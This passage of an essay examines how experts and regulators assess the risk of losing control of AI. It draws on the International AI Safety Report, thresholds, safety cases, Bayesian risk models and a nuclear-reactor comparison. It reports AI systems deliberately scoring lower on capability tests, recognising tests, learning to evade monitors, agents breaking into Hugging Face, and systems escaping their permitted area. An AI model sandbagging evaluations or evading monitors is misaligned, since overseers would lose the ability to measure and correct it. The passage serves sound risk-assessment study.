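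The fullest official account of how people could lose control of AI systems comes from a group of over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions that would all have to be met first. The systems would need the ability to undermine control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity to do so.

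This suggests measures that don't depend on knowing which goals training produces. A company can restrict a system's ability to open accounts, make payments or run code on outside computers, and can keep it away from power grids and banks. These limits would help whether the system is scheming or merely making mistakes. They would help less if the system could persuade its users to lift them, so a company that relies on them should also test how persuasive the system is.

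People who understand the mechanism also know what to watch for. AI systems have become better at telling tests from real use. In some experiments, they scored lower on tests of ability after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Suppose safe systems pass a safety test 95% of the time and dangerous ones pass it 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is safe by almost five. But if dangerous systems recognise the test and also pass it 95% of the time, a pass is no evidence of safety. A regulator who knew only the pass rate couldn't tell these situations apart.

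Bengio and colleagues report that when developers penalise AI systems for evading oversight, the systems can learn to evade the monitors instead. A fall in detected evasions could therefore mean either that the training worked or that the systems got better at avoiding detection, and researchers would need a second way to check which had happened.

Ngo's advice to fall back on habits that have worked before still applies when nobody has a reliable explanation of the mechanism. The airliner's crew would have been in more trouble if they had trusted a wrong theory of the throttle.

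### How institutions express the risk

Official bodies mostly describe the risk of losing control in words. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Their summary of the subject calls the likelihood uncertain and the severity potentially extreme, but gives no probability. Hinton and Narayanan were both senior advisers to the project, so it would have been hard to find a number everyone involved could accept.

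Bengio and colleagues make some firm statements, including that current systems lack the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, and since then AI agents have broken into Hugging Face. People regained control, so the incident doesn't refute the statement, but it shows how quickly such a judgement can need rechecking. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless or harmful policies if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

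*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that public institutes need to decide only whether the uncertainty about a catastrophic loss of control is large enough to deserve sustained study, not whether such a loss is likely. That is a much lower bar, since study is cheap, but institutes still set different priorities. South Korea's institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks.

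Developers mostly set thresholds for what their systems can do. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents that explain how they will manage the risks of more capable systems. Typically, a company commits to adding certain safeguards before it releases a system that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both agree to this, because they only have to agree on what the system can do. However, the companies choose different thresholds and responses, and there is little evidence yet on how well the commitments work.

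Tests often can't show whether a system has crossed such a threshold. In 2025 several companies released systems with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the systems would help novices develop weapons. A company could say this whether the probability was 1% or 60%, and one that tests badly can rule out very little. Being unable to rule out a danger is still a sensible reason to add a cheap safeguard, which, like the testing programme in the example, is worth having at almost any probability, but it would be a poor reason for a pause costing $1 trillion.

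Some companies also use risk matrices, which sort dangers by likelihood and severity. A commenter in the 2023 discussion thought that five verbal categories, from "almost impossible" to "almost certain", were usually precise enough for decisions about extinction from AI, because so much is at stake. But these categories are too coarse when the threshold for a decision falls inside one. One person might call both 1% and 4% "very unlikely", even if the pause is worthwhile only at 4%.

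Other companies ask how much a new system adds to the danger from existing ones. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding the system wouldn't remove dangers that are already there. But if ten successive releases each raise the risk by a tenth, an increase each company might consider acceptable, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high as at the start.

A safety case is closer to what Yudkowsky and others who distrust numbers have asked for. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A developer might argue that a system can't copy itself to outside computers, and that monitors would catch it if it tried. A critic can then attack either claim, for instance by showing that the system deliberately did badly on a test of its ability to copy itself. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers' frameworks now refer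 to safety cases. Calling a system "acceptably safe" still involves an unstated judgement about probability, and someone has to decide how strong the argument must be.

### Numbers for thresholds

Some researchers want to replace these words with calculated estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of the events that lead to a harm, with a probability for each event given the events that influence it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals will try to use a new AI system to attack a hospital network. There is a 30% chance that the system is good enough to be of real help. An attempt succeeds 40% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it isn't. The chance of a successful attack is then:

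0.5 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 7.75%

If tests show that the system is good enough, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. A regulator who had set a limit of 10% would then have a reason to act, and the hospital and the developer could both see the numbers behind the decision.

Most of those numbers would come from experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how to combine their judgements with test results, but warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent and widely discussed failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists how to validate such models as an open question. Validation should be easier for cyberattacks, which happen every day, than for the loss of human control. A network for loss of control would have the same weakness as Carlsmith's six premises, since nobody could check most of its inputs, but it would handle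 the links between those inputs better.

Nuclear power shows that regulators need to know how a system can fail before they can use numbers with some confidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate a plant's accident frequency by working out which combinations of failures would damage the core. If each of a plant's two cooling pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, both will fail about once in 1,000 attempts.

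The engineers can do this because they have records of thousands of pumps and valves and know the physics of what happens when cooling stops. They can also check their results against experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the benchmark, though the reactors differed greatly in design. The three at Fukushima failed together because one tsunami knocked out their power supplies. Even in nuclear power, calculations can be badly wrong when failures share a cause.

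AI developers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a reactor, and they can't yet explain reliably why it produces a particular output. A company may also replace its best AI system within months, whereas a reactor may run for decades on much the same design. And an AI system, unlike a valve, may behave better when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

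Regulators could still set numerical limits for things that developers can count. For example, they could require that an agent leave its permitted area in fewer than one in 10,000 test runs. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without an escape. That is feasible for short tasks, but the result would be much weaker evidence if the agent could tell it was being tested.
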